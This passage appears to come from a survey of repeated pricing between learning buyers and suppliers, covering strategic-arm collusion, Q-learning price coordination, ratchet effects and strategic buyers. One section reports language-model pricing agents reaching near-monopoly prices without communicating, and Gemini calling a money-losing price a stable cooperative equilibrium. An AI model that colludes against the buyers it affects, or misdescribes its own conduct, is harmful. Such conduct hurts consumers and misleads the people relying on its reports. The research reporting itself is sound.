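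The benchmark is a supplier that can predict every order and sets the best price in each period. LUNA's regret against it grows more slowly than $T$ for several common types of retailer, including those that use past demand directly, fit a standard distribution to it, or prepare for the worst case among plausible distributions. For comparison, the best rate for a general bandit problem with $K$ options and variation budget $V_T$ is about $(KV_T)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. In simulations, LUNA did better than three general algorithms that treat each price as a separate option.

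The retailer in this model is much less vulnerable to exploitation than a mean-based buyer because it sees the wholesale price before it orders and learns about its customers rather than about the supplier. The supplier therefore cannot use a period of low prices to get the retailer to accept overcharging later.

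## How several suppliers can share a low-regret buyer

If all suppliers offer the buyer next to nothing, none of them looks better than the others, so the buyer has no external regret. The suppliers can then divide the orders among themselves, provided they can stop each other from offering more. Otherwise, having a second supplier may protect the buyer, because either supplier can win the order by offering a better deal.

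### Strategic arms

In *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms*, Braverman and colleagues model each supplier as a strategic arm, a bandit option that decides how much of the value it creates to pass on. Each round has four steps:

1. The buyer picks one of $K$ suppliers.
2. That supplier, $i$, receives a value $v_{i,t}$ between 0 and 1, drawn from its own distribution with mean $\mu_i$. Only the supplier sees this value.
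3. The supplier passes on an amount $w_{i,t}$, which cannot exceed $v_{i,t}$, and keeps the rest.
4. The buyer sees $w_{i,t}$ and nothing else.

For a broker, $v$ is what a bracket is worth minus the cost of making it, and $w$ is the broker's surplus. The suppliers know each other's distributions and the buyer's purchasing rule, which the buyer fixes in advance. In the explicit version of the model, they also see which supplier the buyer picks in each round and how much that supplier passes on. In the tacit version, they see only which supplier the buyer picks.

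The model suits a buyer that knows little about its market, such as a client who hires contractors without knowing their costs. Staying with one supplier would not help this buyer, because a supplier that is sure of every order has no reason to pass on any savings.

### Competing or sharing

Suppose an order always creates 1 dollar of value with supplier A and 80 cents with supplier B, and the buyer uses EXP3. If the two compete, B can pass on at most 80 cents to the buyer, so A passes on slightly more and in the long run gets almost every order. If neither passes on anything, EXP3 picks them about equally often. The table shows the results in dollars per round.

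| | Competing | Sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier A | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Supplier B | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Buyer | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Sharing wastes 10 cents per round, because half the orders go to the less valuable supplier, but it leaves both suppliers better off. It is not stable by itself, because if A passed on one cent to the buyer while B passed on nothing, EXP3 would move nearly all its orders to A, and A's profit would rise from 50 to 99 cents per round. The suppliers therefore need a way to punish whichever one offers more.

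### Punishment when suppliers see each other's payments

Punishment is easy in the explicit version. Suppose both suppliers create exactly 1 dollar per order. Each passes on nothing until the other passes something on, then passes on the full dollar in every later round.

If A breaks the arrangement, it can gain at most 1 dollar in that round. From then on, B offers the buyer a full dollar every time, so whatever A keeps from an order is what the buyer loses by not going to B. These losses add up to regret, which a low-regret buyer keeps below some bound $\delta$, so A gains at most $\delta+1$ in total. If the buyer uses EXP3 for a million rounds, that is about 1,670 dollars, while sharing earns each supplier 500,000. B's threat is credible because once both suppliers pass on everything, neither can earn much by passing on less.

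Braverman and colleagues conclude that, for every low-regret algorithm, some set of suppliers has a $(\delta+1)$-Nash equilibrium in which the buyer gets exactly zero. The better the buyer's regret guarantee, the less a supplier can gain by deviating from this equilibrium.

The theorem covers every low-regret buyer, mean-based or not. Low swap regret stops a single supplier from gaining by manipulation, but it does not help the buyer here, because suppliers that act together can offer nothing from the start, as a monopolist could, without manipulating the buyer.

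### Punishment when suppliers see only who gets the order

In the tacit version, a supplier cannot see what its rivals pass on, but it can count their orders. If a rival gets far more than its share, it may be paying the buyer more. It may also be innocent, because a low-regret algorithm can favor one supplier even when all of them offer the same. The suppliers therefore need to keep the split even before they can treat an uneven one as evidence. For $K$ suppliers, each follows this rule:

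1. If any rival has ever been at least $B$ orders ahead, pass on the full value from then on.
2. Otherwise, use the buyer's algorithm and the history so far to calculate $p_i$, the probability that the buyer will pick this supplier now.
3. Pass on $\theta(1-p_i)$, where $\theta$ is a small amount.

When the buyer is unlikely to pick a supplier, that supplier offers a little more, and the buyer's learning shifts orders back to it. With two suppliers, the proof uses a simpler rule under which a supplier offers $\theta$ only when it is behind and less likely to get the next order. If A pulls ahead while B offers $\theta$ more, each order to A adds $\theta$ to the buyer's regret for not choosing B. Since that regret must stay below $\delta$, A's lead cannot grow much beyond the order of $\delta/\theta$.

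A larger $\theta$ keeps the split more even but gives more to the buyer. The proof for $K$ suppliers uses $\theta=\sqrt{K\delta/T}$ and $B=7\sqrt{KT\delta}$ to balance these effects. The buyer then receives at most order $\sqrt{KT\delta}$ in total, and no supplier can gain more than that order by deviating. Both quantities are $o(T)$, so they approach zero per round as $T$ grows.

As the number of rounds grows, $\theta$ and the punishment threshold's share of the rounds approach zero slowly. With two suppliers, a million rounds and the smallest $\delta$ the theorem allows, $\theta$ is about 6 cents, and a supplier starts to punish only when it is 366,000 orders behind, or about 37 percent of the rounds. At a billion rounds, $\theta$ falls to 1.2 cents and the threshold to about 7 percent of the rounds.

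### Why the gap must be small

The best supplier always has the option of competing. If it passes on slightly more than the second-best supplier can, it keeps about $\mu_1-\mu_2$ per round. An even split gives it $\mu_1/K$ per round, so sharing requires

$$\mu_1-\mu_2\le\frac{\mu_1}{K}.$$

In the example, A earns 50 cents by sharing and 20 by competing. If eight more suppliers like B joined, A would earn only 10 cents by sharing, so it would do better to compete.

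Two suppliers don't need the condition if they split the orders unevenly. Suppose A creates 1 dollar per order and B only 30 cents. A would reject an even split, because it can earn 70 cents by competing. If A gets 80 percent of the orders, it earns 80 cents and B earns 6, so both earn more than they would by competing. Braverman and colleagues prove that two suppliers can maintain such a split for almost any values, but leave open whether three or more can.

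### What the suppliers need to know

These theorems show that a bad equilibrium exists, but not that suppliers will find it. To follow the tacit rule, suppliers must know the buyer's algorithm well enough to predict its next choice, and they must all use the same $\theta$ and $B$. Braverman and colleagues also leave open whether there are other equilibria in which a low-regret buyer earns a lot. They show that a buyer can earn close to the second-best supplier's value by using an auction-like rule instead.

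Suppliers that lack the information can get it by communicating with one another. *Strategic Arms with Side Communication Prevail Over Low-Regret MAB Algorithms* (Ben Yahmed, Calauzènes and Perchet, 2024) connects the suppliers in a network. Each supplier needs the average for the whole group to calculate $p_i$. Before each order, it repeatedly averages its own figures with those of its neighbors until it has a good estimate of that average. A supplier gains nothing by lying to its neighbors, because the lie either leaves the split unchanged or triggers the punishment.

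One test of the scheme had 10 suppliers, 500,000 rounds and a buyer that used a version of EXP3. The three best suppliers created an average value of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 per order, and the other seven created 0.40. The buyer divided its orders about evenly and collected 105,169 in total, or 0.21 per round. Competition between the two best suppliers would have given it about 0.85 per round.

The buyer still received almost 40 percent of the value, because the average order created about 0.54 when orders were split evenly. The test could not show whether the punishment works, because under the formula for $B$ a supplier starts to punish only when it is about 825,000 orders short of its share, and the whole test had fewer rounds than that. Suppliers that exchange data before every order are running an ordinary cartel, which competition authorities already know how to prosecute.

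### Suppliers that want orders rather than profit

Feng, Parkes and Xu (2019), in *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation*, reach a much more reassuring result for buyers under different assumptions. In their model, suppliers want as many orders as possible, regardless of profit per order. Supplier $i$ can make its results look better when the buyer picks it, for example with discounts, up to a total budget of $B_i$. It sees only its own history. The best supplier never makes its results look worse.

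Under these assumptions, three standard algorithms have regret of order $\max(B, K\ln T)$ at most, where $B$ is the combined budget of all the suppliers except the best. The three are UCB, $\varepsilon$-greedy and Thompson sampling, which draws a random estimate for each supplier from its current beliefs and picks the highest. For UCB, supplier $i$ adds at most

$$\max\left\{3B_i,\ \frac{81\sigma^2\ln T}{\Delta_i}\right\}+1+3\Delta_i$$

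to the regret, where $\sigma$ measures the noise in the results and $\Delta_i$ is the gap between supplier $i$ and the best one. Suppose a supplier's brackets leave the broker 1 dollar worse off than the best ones, the noise is also 1 dollar, and the supplier has 500 dollars to spend on discounts. Over 10,000 rounds, it costs the broker at most about 1,500 dollars, however it times the discounts.

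The supplier runs out of influence because its spending affects its average less with each new order. If its average is 1 dollar too low to compete, it has to spend about $n$ dollars to look competitive for $n$ orders. Against UCB, its best strategy is to spend the whole budget on the first order. In simulations with three suppliers and 10,000 rounds, regret rose roughly in line with the budget, and Thompson sampling did better than the other two algorithms.

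The result is consistent with the theorems on sharing because it assumes that the best supplier never makes its results look worse. When suppliers share a buyer, the best supplier breaks this assumption by withholding nearly all its value in every round, so the total amount withheld grows in proportion to $T$. Feng and colleagues point out that an opponent who can also worsen the best option's results needs a budget of only order $\ln T$ to mislead UCB or $\varepsilon$-greedy in a constant share of rounds. Their guarantee suits a platform on which sellers earn a fixed fee per order and spend a little on attracting customers, but it does not cover suppliers that set their own margins.

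### Learning sellers and a learning buyer

In seminar slides from April 2021, Watt and Aybas simulate a buyer that sees prices before it orders but has to learn how much it values the goods. The buyer uses a version of UCB in every simulation, while the sellers' behavior varies.

The single seller described earlier usually charged 1.30 for a good worth 1.40 on average. In 22 percent of rounds, it asked for 1.50, and the buyer still accepted 82 percent of those offers. UCB's bonus for uncertainty can make a good look more valuable than it is.

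The buyer did well against three sellers that learned independently. The sellers' goods were worth 1.20, 1.60 and 1.40 on average. The seller of the most valuable good charged 0.50 or 0.70, the two lowest prices on the list, in 63 percent of rounds. At 0.70, the buyer kept 0.90 of the good's average value of 1.60.

In the third case, the sellers follow a shared rule for raising prices together, without knowing what their goods are worth to the buyer:

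1. Each starts at a random price and keeps it for a fixed number of rounds.
2. A seller that has sold clearly more than its even share then raises its price by one step.
3. If the buyer has declined to buy too often, all sellers lower their prices by one step.
4. If any seller departs from the rule, all charge their lowest price above cost from then on.

The rule is meant to raise prices almost to the value of each good while keeping sales even across sellers. Watt and Aybas state that it is an approximate equilibrium if each seller earns more from its share of the orders than the best seller could earn in the price war. The slides illustrate the rule with goods worth 1.30, 1.50 and 1.40 and no production costs. If the lowest possible price were 0.50, as in the one-seller case, the best seller could make about 0.50 per round in the price war. This is at least as much as it would earn from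 a third of the orders at a price of 1.50, so the sellers need to be able to threaten lower prices to deter it. The slides present the equilibrium as a claim and list formal proofs as a next step.

The independent sellers give the most encouraging result here for a buyer, since they could have learned to share and instead cut their prices. But this is one example with one type of learning algorithm, UCB, which doesn't track how rivals react to a price.

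### Sellers that remember past prices

Sellers that remember past prices may do better. In the best-known experiment, by Emilio Calvano and colleagues in 2020, the buyers are many consumers with fixed tastes rather than a learning program. The experiment therefore tests whether sellers learn to coordinate with each other, not whether they can exploit a low-regret buyer.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of sellers. In each period, both sellers chose from 15 prices for products that cost 1 to make. They used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated long-run profit from each price in each state. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate and tries other prices less and less often. The state was the two prices from the previous period. If each seller maximized its profit given the other's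 price, both would charge about 1.47, while a monopolist would charge 1.93. The trained pairs charged about 1.78 on average, two-thirds of the way from the first price to the second.

Calvano and colleagues argued that the sellers had learned to punish undercutting. When the experimenters forced one seller to cut its price for a single period, the other cut its price too, and both then returned to the old level. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same pattern in 98 percent of their pairs, and in 92 percent the forced cut lost money for the seller that made it. They then stopped the learning and ran further tests on the finished strategies:

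- A forced price increase led the rival to cut its price in 960 of 1,024 pairs, much as a forced cut did.
- In 89 percent of pairs, prices returned to the same pattern from every possible starting point, so the return after a cut does not show that anyone was reacting to the cut as such.
- Facing a program that kept its price high until someone undercut it and then charged the competitive price for good, 77 percent of sellers undercut it within four periods.
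- When sellers from different pairs met, their average price fell from 67 to 13 percent of the way between the competitive and monopoly prices.
- The best possible series of prices against the partner's finished strategy would have raised a seller's profit by 17.5 percent on average.

They conclude that prices stay high because neither seller ever tries the profitable deviations. When they trained five pairs under conditions closer to those of the original experiment, the possible gain fell to 10.4 percent.

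### What counts as collusion

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested Q-learning sellers in the same market and concluded that the sellers do punish price cuts. Tran and Yu copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to change its price for one period, and compared what happened next with the original. The copy and the original used the same random numbers, so any difference came from the forced change. For every cent one seller cut its price, its rival cut by 1.3 cents in the next period. A seller maximizing its current profit would have cut by 0.29 to 0.44 cents. The forced cut also lost money.

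The two studies largely agree on the facts but apply different standards. Tran and Yu call an arrangement enforced if the rival's response makes a one-period deviation unprofitable, whatever rule produces the response. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ask whether any deviation would be profitable, including a planned series of price cuts. The second standard is more useful to a buyer that wants to know whether high prices will last, because a supplier with a better program could find and use a profitable deviation.

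High prices alone meet neither standard. In Tran and Yu's simulated financial market, Q-learning traders held back their orders, which moved trading 86 percent of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level. A trader that stopped holding back earned more, and the others did not react. The traders had stopped placing aggressive orders because random noise had made those orders look bad early on.

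Another approach is to check a seller's regret. In the earlier example of two bracket makers that both charge $9, each gives up $2.49 per order by not undercutting the other. Regret this high shows that a seller is either colluding or using a bad algorithm. According to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms*, this check can miss high prices when the regulator does not know the sellers' costs. If the regulator thought that a bracket cost $8.90 to make instead of $4, the regret would appear to be only 4 cents per order.

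A regulator could also limit what suppliers see. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) argues against banning all implicit information exchange. It argues instead for separating the information a supplier needs to set a sensible price from the information that helps suppliers coordinate. In the tacit version of the strategic-arms model, the harmful information is who gets each order. Hiding it would do little with only two suppliers, because each can work out the other's orders from its own.

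### How long coordination takes

*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) estimates that Q-learning sellers need about a million periods to reach high prices. At one price change per hour, that would take 114 years. Sellers cannot learn to collude while they are exploring, because a rival that sets random prices doesn't punish anyone. They also have to estimate a separate value for every price in every state.

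Sellers learn to coordinate only with the partner they trained with. When Calvano and colleagues matched sellers from different pairs and let them continue learning, the sellers recovered only part of their extra profit, and that took tens of thousands of periods. A buyer that brings in a new supplier may therefore get lower prices for a long time. Giving sellers more prices to choose from also weakens coordination. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that, with the same amount of training, increasing the number of possible prices from 15 to 200 reduced the average markup from 64 to 23 percent of the way to the monopoly price.

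In German petrol retailing, margins rose in local markets with two stations after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. The rise took a couple of years, which is probably too fast for Q-learning from scratch to explain. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) summarizes this evidence along with research on Amazon, where automated repricing shows patterns consistent with tacit collusion (coordination without an agreement).

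### High prices without punishment

Sellers can also end up with high prices through errors in their estimates. In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026), each seller estimates how its sales depend on its price, charges the price that looks best, and repeats the process. The sellers experiment independently, but their prices become correlated. When a seller's price and its rival's tend to rise together, the seller loses few customers by raising its price, so a seller that leaves the rival out of its model concludes that customers hardly care about price. Other recent studies of similar methods found that independent experiments lead to competitive prices, so the outcome depends on the details of the learning method.

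The feedback sellers receive also affects their prices. In a simple pricing game that *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* discusses, sellers ended up charging competitive prices when they could see what every price would have earned, but charged more when they saw only the result of the price they had chosen.

In *The Invisible Handshake*, Foscari and colleagues find persistent overpricing between the two sides of a market rather than among rival sellers. A market maker decides how strongly trades move the price, and a trader decides how much to buy or sell. Both own some of the asset and measure their success by the market value of their holdings, so both gain when the price rises. The paper proves that when the two use certain simple learning methods, they learn to keep pushing the price above the level that outside shocks alone would produce, without any communication. This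 shared interest disappears if their combined holdings are zero.

Foscari and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept that leaves out the forces that would normally hold prices down. The result could apply to a broker that values a large stock of brackets at the latest price, since a higher price raises the value of that stock. A broker that resells each bracket at once doesn't have this reason to want high prices.

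Coordination can lower prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, Zhao and Berman (2025) simulated Q-learning sellers that set prices and bid for advertising space on a shopping site. When consumers found it hard to search beyond the top results, the sellers learned to bid less for advertising, and their lower costs led to prices below the competitive level. Data on about 2 million Amazon products fit this prediction, with lower prices where searching was hard and pricing algorithms were widely used.

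### Language models as sellers

Language models need far fewer than a million periods. Lee had the cheapest versions of Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT set prices in a market with four sellers, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Lee instructed the models to maximize long-run profit and did not mention competitors' strategies. The models could not communicate, but received everyone's prices for the last 20 periods. Each combination of models played 20 runs of 200 periods. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

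| Sellers in the market | Average price | Share of the extra monopoly profit |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

The figure for GPT is negative because its sellers' prices drifted so far above the monopoly price that they lost customers, not because the sellers competed. Buyers did best with one seller of each type, but mixing types did not always help them, since the Gemini and Claude sellers earned more together than either model did alone.

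Most of the high prices seem to come from the models' opening prices and the point at which they stop cutting. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, and both cut their prices for about 30 periods before nearly stopping. After that, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its price only 22 percent of the time, and Claude 18 percent. A buyer could therefore expect a supplier to win orders by slightly undercutting Gemini or Claude without starting a price war. In the mixed markets, DeepSeek took the largest share of the profit this way, while Gemini, which set the highest prices, earned less than either DeepSeek or Claude.

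The models' explanations do not reliably describe their behavior. In four runs, Gemini sellers kept their price at 3.00, where they earned less than half the competitive profit, and described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

Tran and Yu tested whether language models punish price cuts. Only GPT-5.2 punished them, out of nine pricing agents that worked from instructions alone. It matched a 10 percent cut in full, but reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level. Several other agents wrote about price wars or retaliation but never retaliated.

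They also trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, by reinforcement learning against different rivals. Against copies of itself, it learned to charge a fixed markup close to the competitive one, regardless of its rival's price. Against a rival that copied its last price, it learned to keep its price high. Against a rival that often undercut it, it learned to match the cuts.

When each of the last two versions played against a copy of itself, both sellers charged about twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. But a seller trained against the copying rival would have gained by cutting its price by 10 percent, because its partner did not react. Between sellers trained against the undercutting rival, the same cut lost money in four of nine training runs, while cuts of up to 5 percent still paid.

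## When a purchase reveals what the buyer will pay

A buyer that expects a supplier to learn from its purchases may refuse a price it would pay in a one-time sale. This is called the ratchet effect.

The original case comes from central planning, where planners raised a factory's target after a good year, so managers produced less than they could. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) analyzes this as a two-period game between a firm and a planner who does not know how productive the firm is. The planner offers a payment scheme, sees the firm's output and then offers a new scheme. Because the planner pays less generously after concluding that the firm is productive, a productive firm can gain by imitating an unproductive one. The firm would have no reason to do this if the planner could commit to both schemes at the start. Without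 that commitment, the planner may have to pay more per unit in the first period than would otherwise be best, to persuade the firm to reveal its productivity.

Hart and Tirole (1988), in *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, applied the idea to a seller and a buyer. At first, only the buyer knows what the good is worth to it, but trade gradually reveals this to the seller.

### A two-round example

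Suppose only one supplier makes a certain bracket, at no cost, and a broker needs one in each of two rounds. A bracket is worth either 10 or 6 dollars to the broker in both rounds, with equal probability, and only the broker knows which. If there were only one round, the supplier would charge 6 dollars and always sell, because a price of 10 would sell only half the time and earn 5 on average.

The broker gives the second round a weight of $d$, where 1 means that it cares equally about both rounds and 0 that it ignores the second. If the supplier starts with a price $p$ between 6 and 10, a broker with a value of 6 refuses. One with a value of 10 has two options:

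- If it accepts, it gains $10-p$ now. The supplier then knows that the value is 10 and charges 10 in the second round, which leaves the broker nothing.
- If it refuses, it looks like a broker with a value of 6. The supplier charges 6 in the second round, and the broker gains 4, which counts as $4d$.

The broker therefore accepts only if $p\le 10-4d$. With $d=1$, the broker rejects any first-round price above 6 dollars. The supplier charges 6 dollars in both rounds, earns 12 dollars and learns nothing about what the broker would pay. A broker with a value of 10 keeps 8 dollars over the two rounds.

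An impatient broker is easier to probe. With $d=0.25$, it accepts any first price up to 9 dollars. If the supplier charges 9, it earns 19 dollars over two rounds from a broker with the high value and 6 from one with the low value, an average of 12.50. For a supplier that does not discount the second round, the general formula is

$$\tfrac12\bigl[(10-4d)+10\bigr]+\tfrac12\cdot 6 = 13-2d,$$

which exceeds 12 only if $d$ is below 1/2.

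Recognizing a returning customer can even cost the supplier money. Suppose four brokers in five have the high value, and $d=1$. A supplier that cannot tell its customers apart charges 10 in both rounds and earns an average of 16 dollars per broker. A supplier that recognizes them cannot do this, because if every high-value broker accepted 10 in the first round, the supplier would infer from a refusal that the broker's value was 6 and lower the second price to 6. Some high-value brokers would therefore refuse. The supplier does best to charge 6 and then 10, for an average of 14 dollars. Liang, in *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, a lecture note on Hart and Tirole's model, likewise states that over any finite number of periods, a supplier that rents out a good to customers it recognizes, and cannot commit to its prices, earns less than one with anonymous customers.

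### More rounds and partial commitment

The supplier does worse as the number of rounds grows. *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales* (Devanur, Peres and Sivan, 2014) considers a buyer with a fixed value who is as patient as the supplier. It cites earlier proofs that, if there are finitely many possible values, the supplier charges the lowest one in all but the last few rounds.

If the buyer's value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1 dollar, a supplier that commits to a price of 50 cents earns 250 dollars on average over 1,000 rounds. Without commitment, its total revenue stays below a fixed amount, however many rounds there are. If it promises only that it will never raise the price after a purchase, its revenue grows roughly as $\sqrt{n/2}$ over $n$ rounds, or about 22 dollars over 1,000. Devanur and colleagues interpret the one- and two-year contracts of phone and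 internet companies as promises of this kind.

All of this depends on the supplier selling to one buyer at a time. Devanur and colleagues describe a follow-up in which several buyers face the same posted price each day. The supplier then earns a constant fraction of what it would earn under full commitment, because it can no longer tailor the price to what one buyer has revealed.

### Strategic regret

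Hart and Tirole's supplier knows how likely each value is. In *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013) study a supplier that has to learn this from the buyer's decisions. The supplier announces its pricing algorithm, and the buyer chooses the purchasing strategy that earns it the most against that algorithm.

Ordinary bandit algorithms do badly here. If the supplier sets prices with UCB or EXP3, the buyer can accept only prices below, say, 50 cents, and the algorithm will learn to charge less than 50 cents. The supplier has little external regret, because higher prices would not have sold. It has little policy regret either, since the buyer's rule ignores past prices. Amin and colleagues therefore compare the supplier's revenue with what it could have earned from a truthful buyer, one that buys whenever the price is no higher than its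 value:

$$\mathrm{SR}_T = T\,p^*\Pr(v\ge p^*)-\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}a_tp_t\right].$$

This is the supplier's strategic regret. Here $p^*$ is the best fixed price for a supplier that knows the distribution of the buyer's value $v$, and $a_t$ is 1 if the buyer accepts the price $p_t$ and 0 otherwise.

The lowest strategic regret a supplier can guarantee depends on the buyer's patience. If the buyer gives round $t$ a weight of $\gamma^{t-1}$, its horizon is $T_\gamma=\sum_t\gamma^{t-1}$, roughly the number of rounds it cares about. When the buyer's values lie between 0 and 1, every pricing algorithm has a strategic regret of at least $T_\gamma/12$ for some buyer. A buyer that does not discount has $T_\gamma=T$, so the supplier's worst-case regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

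The proof turns the repeated sale into a single one:

1. Ask the buyer for its value.
2. Simulate how a buyer with that value would best respond to the pricing algorithm.
3. Draw one of the simulated rounds at random, with probabilities proportional to the buyer's weights, and carry out its result.
4. An honest answer is best for the buyer, because the simulated behavior is already the best for its true value.
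5. In a single sale where honesty is best, there is always some value at which the supplier's revenue falls short of that value by at least a tenth of a dollar. The repeated algorithm must have a similar shortfall in each round the buyer cares about.

The supplier can still learn what the buyer would pay by charging random prices regardless of the buyer's behavior. The buyer would then have no reason to lie, and the supplier would soon have a good estimate of the distribution of prices the buyer is willing to pay. But it cannot profit from the estimate, because a patient buyer would decide differently if its decisions affected later prices.

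Amin and colleagues propose a pricing rule for a supplier facing a less patient buyer with a fixed value. The supplier starts at the highest possible price and multiplies it by $\beta=\sqrt T/(1+\sqrt T)$ after each refusal. Once the buyer accepts a price, the supplier keeps it. The supplier's strategic regret is at most of order $T_\gamma\sqrt T$.

The table shows the results of applying the rule to 10,000 orders from a buyer who values each order at 6 dollars. The price starts at 10 dollars and falls by about 1 percent after each refusal. A supplier that knew the buyer's value could earn 60,000 dollars.

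| Discount per round | Buyer's horizon, in rounds | First price accepted | Supplier's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the current round counts | 1 | $5.96 | $59,300 |
| 10% | 10 | $5.50 | $54,700 |
| 1% | 100 | $3.03 | $29,900 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | $0.55 | $5,300 |

The most patient buyer refuses 292 times before it starts to buy. It loses little by waiting, because it discounts future purchases by only 0.1 percent per round, so later purchases count for almost as much as the ones it gave up.

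### Prices that discourage refusals

A supplier could find a truthful buyer's value quickly by binary search, but a strategic buyer could use a single false refusal to halve the highest price the supplier ever tries again. Lowering the price slowly avoids this but takes longer. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014), in *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, show that any rule that only lowers its price until the first sale has regret of at least order $\sqrt T$, even against some truthful buyers.

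In their solution, the supplier searches quickly but penalizes each refusal by repeating the same price for a fixed number of rounds before lowering it. The buyer loses the purchases it could have made in those rounds, and an impatient buyer cares little about a discount that comes so late. The regret is of order $T_\gamma\log T\log\log T$ if the supplier knows an upper limit on the buyer's patience.

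For the buyer in the table with a 10 percent discount per round, repeating each refused price for 80 rounds limits the supplier's loss to about 2,700 dollars, half the loss under the gradual rule. With a 1 percent discount, the supplier has to repeat each refused price for about ten times as many rounds, which limits the loss to about 27,000 dollars, only slightly less than the 30,100 lost under the gradual rule.

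If the buyer's value changes randomly from round to round, the supplier learns less about the next order from one refusal. In Amin and colleagues' algorithm, the supplier tries every price for a while, charges the most profitable one until the end of the phase, and repeats this in longer and longer phases. The long trial periods make lying expensive for the buyer and give the supplier better data. *Revenue Optimization against Strategic Buyers*, by Mohri and Muñoz Medina, reduces the regret for random values to order $\log T+1/\log(1/\gamma)$ when the supplier chooses from a finite list of prices. For fixed values and a given discount rate, *On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions* (2017) gives an algorithm whose regret grows as $\log\log T$, which is the slowest growth possible.

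Most of this work considers one buyer at a time. In *Strategy-robust Online Learning in Contextual Pricing*, Huh and Kandasamy (2026) study a supplier that uses information about each sale to set prices for many buyers, whose values can change in any way. They call a pricing method strategy-robust if the supplier does well in every Nash equilibrium among the buyers.

In their method, the supplier secretly decides at random in each round whether to learn from the buyer's bid. Suppose that underbidding costs a buyer 2 dollars today and would save it 5 dollars later if the supplier learned from the bid. If the supplier learns from only one round in ten, the expected saving is 50 cents, which is less than the 2-dollar cost, so underbidding no longer pays.

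The guarantee allows a small fixed loss per round because, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can eliminate that loss, even when buyers are truthful. It also holds only if every buyer discounts the future by at least a known rate. So the 2013 result on perfectly patient buyers still limits what any supplier can do.

### A buyer that does not know its own value

The buyers so far know what the goods are worth to them. A new broker or router usually has to learn this as well. The UCB buyer that Watt and Aybas simulated with a single seller did so, and kept very little surplus. Rhuggenaath and colleagues (2020), in *Low-Regret Algorithms for Strategic Buyers with Unknown Valuations in Repeated Posted-Price Auctions*, designed a buyer that learns its value and tries to bring prices down at the same time:

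1. At first, the buyer follows a version of UCB. It buys whenever an optimistic estimate of its average value is at least as high as the price.
2. It then goes through a long period in which it accepts only prices well below its estimate.
3. After that, it returns to ordinary buying but starts further periods of withholding at random moments. It tries several price limits in turn and records how low prices are after each. Its final limit is slightly above the lowest level it recorded.

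Many learning sellers, including those that use EXP3, give more weight to a price each time the buyer accepts it. The buyer can therefore make low prices more likely by refusing high ones and accepting low ones. The buyer does not need to know the seller's algorithm. Whatever the seller does, the buyer's regret, judged on the prices that occurred, grows no faster than $\sqrt{T\log T}$, because the share of rounds in which the buyer withholds purchases shrinks as $T$ grows.

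It shrinks slowly, though. With the settings used in the tests and 200,000 rounds, each period of withholding lasts 87 rounds, and the next starts on average about 90 rounds after it ends. The buyer therefore withholds in about half of the later rounds.

Rhuggenaath and colleagues ran each test 100 times, with up to a million rounds. Against a seller that used a version of EXP3, the strategic buyer earned 2.5 to 3 times as much as an ordinary buyer, which bought when the price looked good. When the seller's lowest price was only 0.05 below the buyer's average value, on a scale from 0 to 1, the strategic buyer still earned about twice as much. Against a seller that chose prices at random, the strategic buyer earned only 70 to 80 percent as much as the ordinary buyer, because refusals had no effect on later prices.

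### When refusing pays

A buyer that refuses an offer loses the surplus from today's purchase, or less if it can buy elsewhere. Suppose a bracket is worth 10 dollars to a broker and supplier A charges 7. If nobody else sells the bracket, refusing costs the broker 3 dollars. If refusing has a 50 percent chance of lowering A's later prices by 50 cents, it saves the broker an average of 25 cents on each later order, so the broker needs more than 12 later orders to come out ahead.

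If supplier B sells an equally good bracket for 7.20, refusing A costs the broker only 20 cents, and one later order is enough to make up for it. Refusing is therefore cheapest when suppliers compete. It also reveals less, because A cannot tell whether the broker places a low value on the bracket or has a better offer.

A buyer gains nothing by refusing a price if the supplier's prices do not depend on that buyer's decisions. The supplier may have committed to a price list, or may sell to so many customers that one buyer hardly affects its estimates. Refusing is also a poor strategy for all but the most patient buyers if the supplier repeats refused prices for a long time, as Mohri and Muñoz Medina recommend. A broker with a deadline has little time to wait, because an order it fails to fill today may be worthless next week.

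The supplier's beliefs about other buyers matter too. In *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication* (Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2025), some buyers are sophisticated and consider later prices, while others are naive and buy whenever the price is no higher than their value. The supplier cannot tell which kind it faces.

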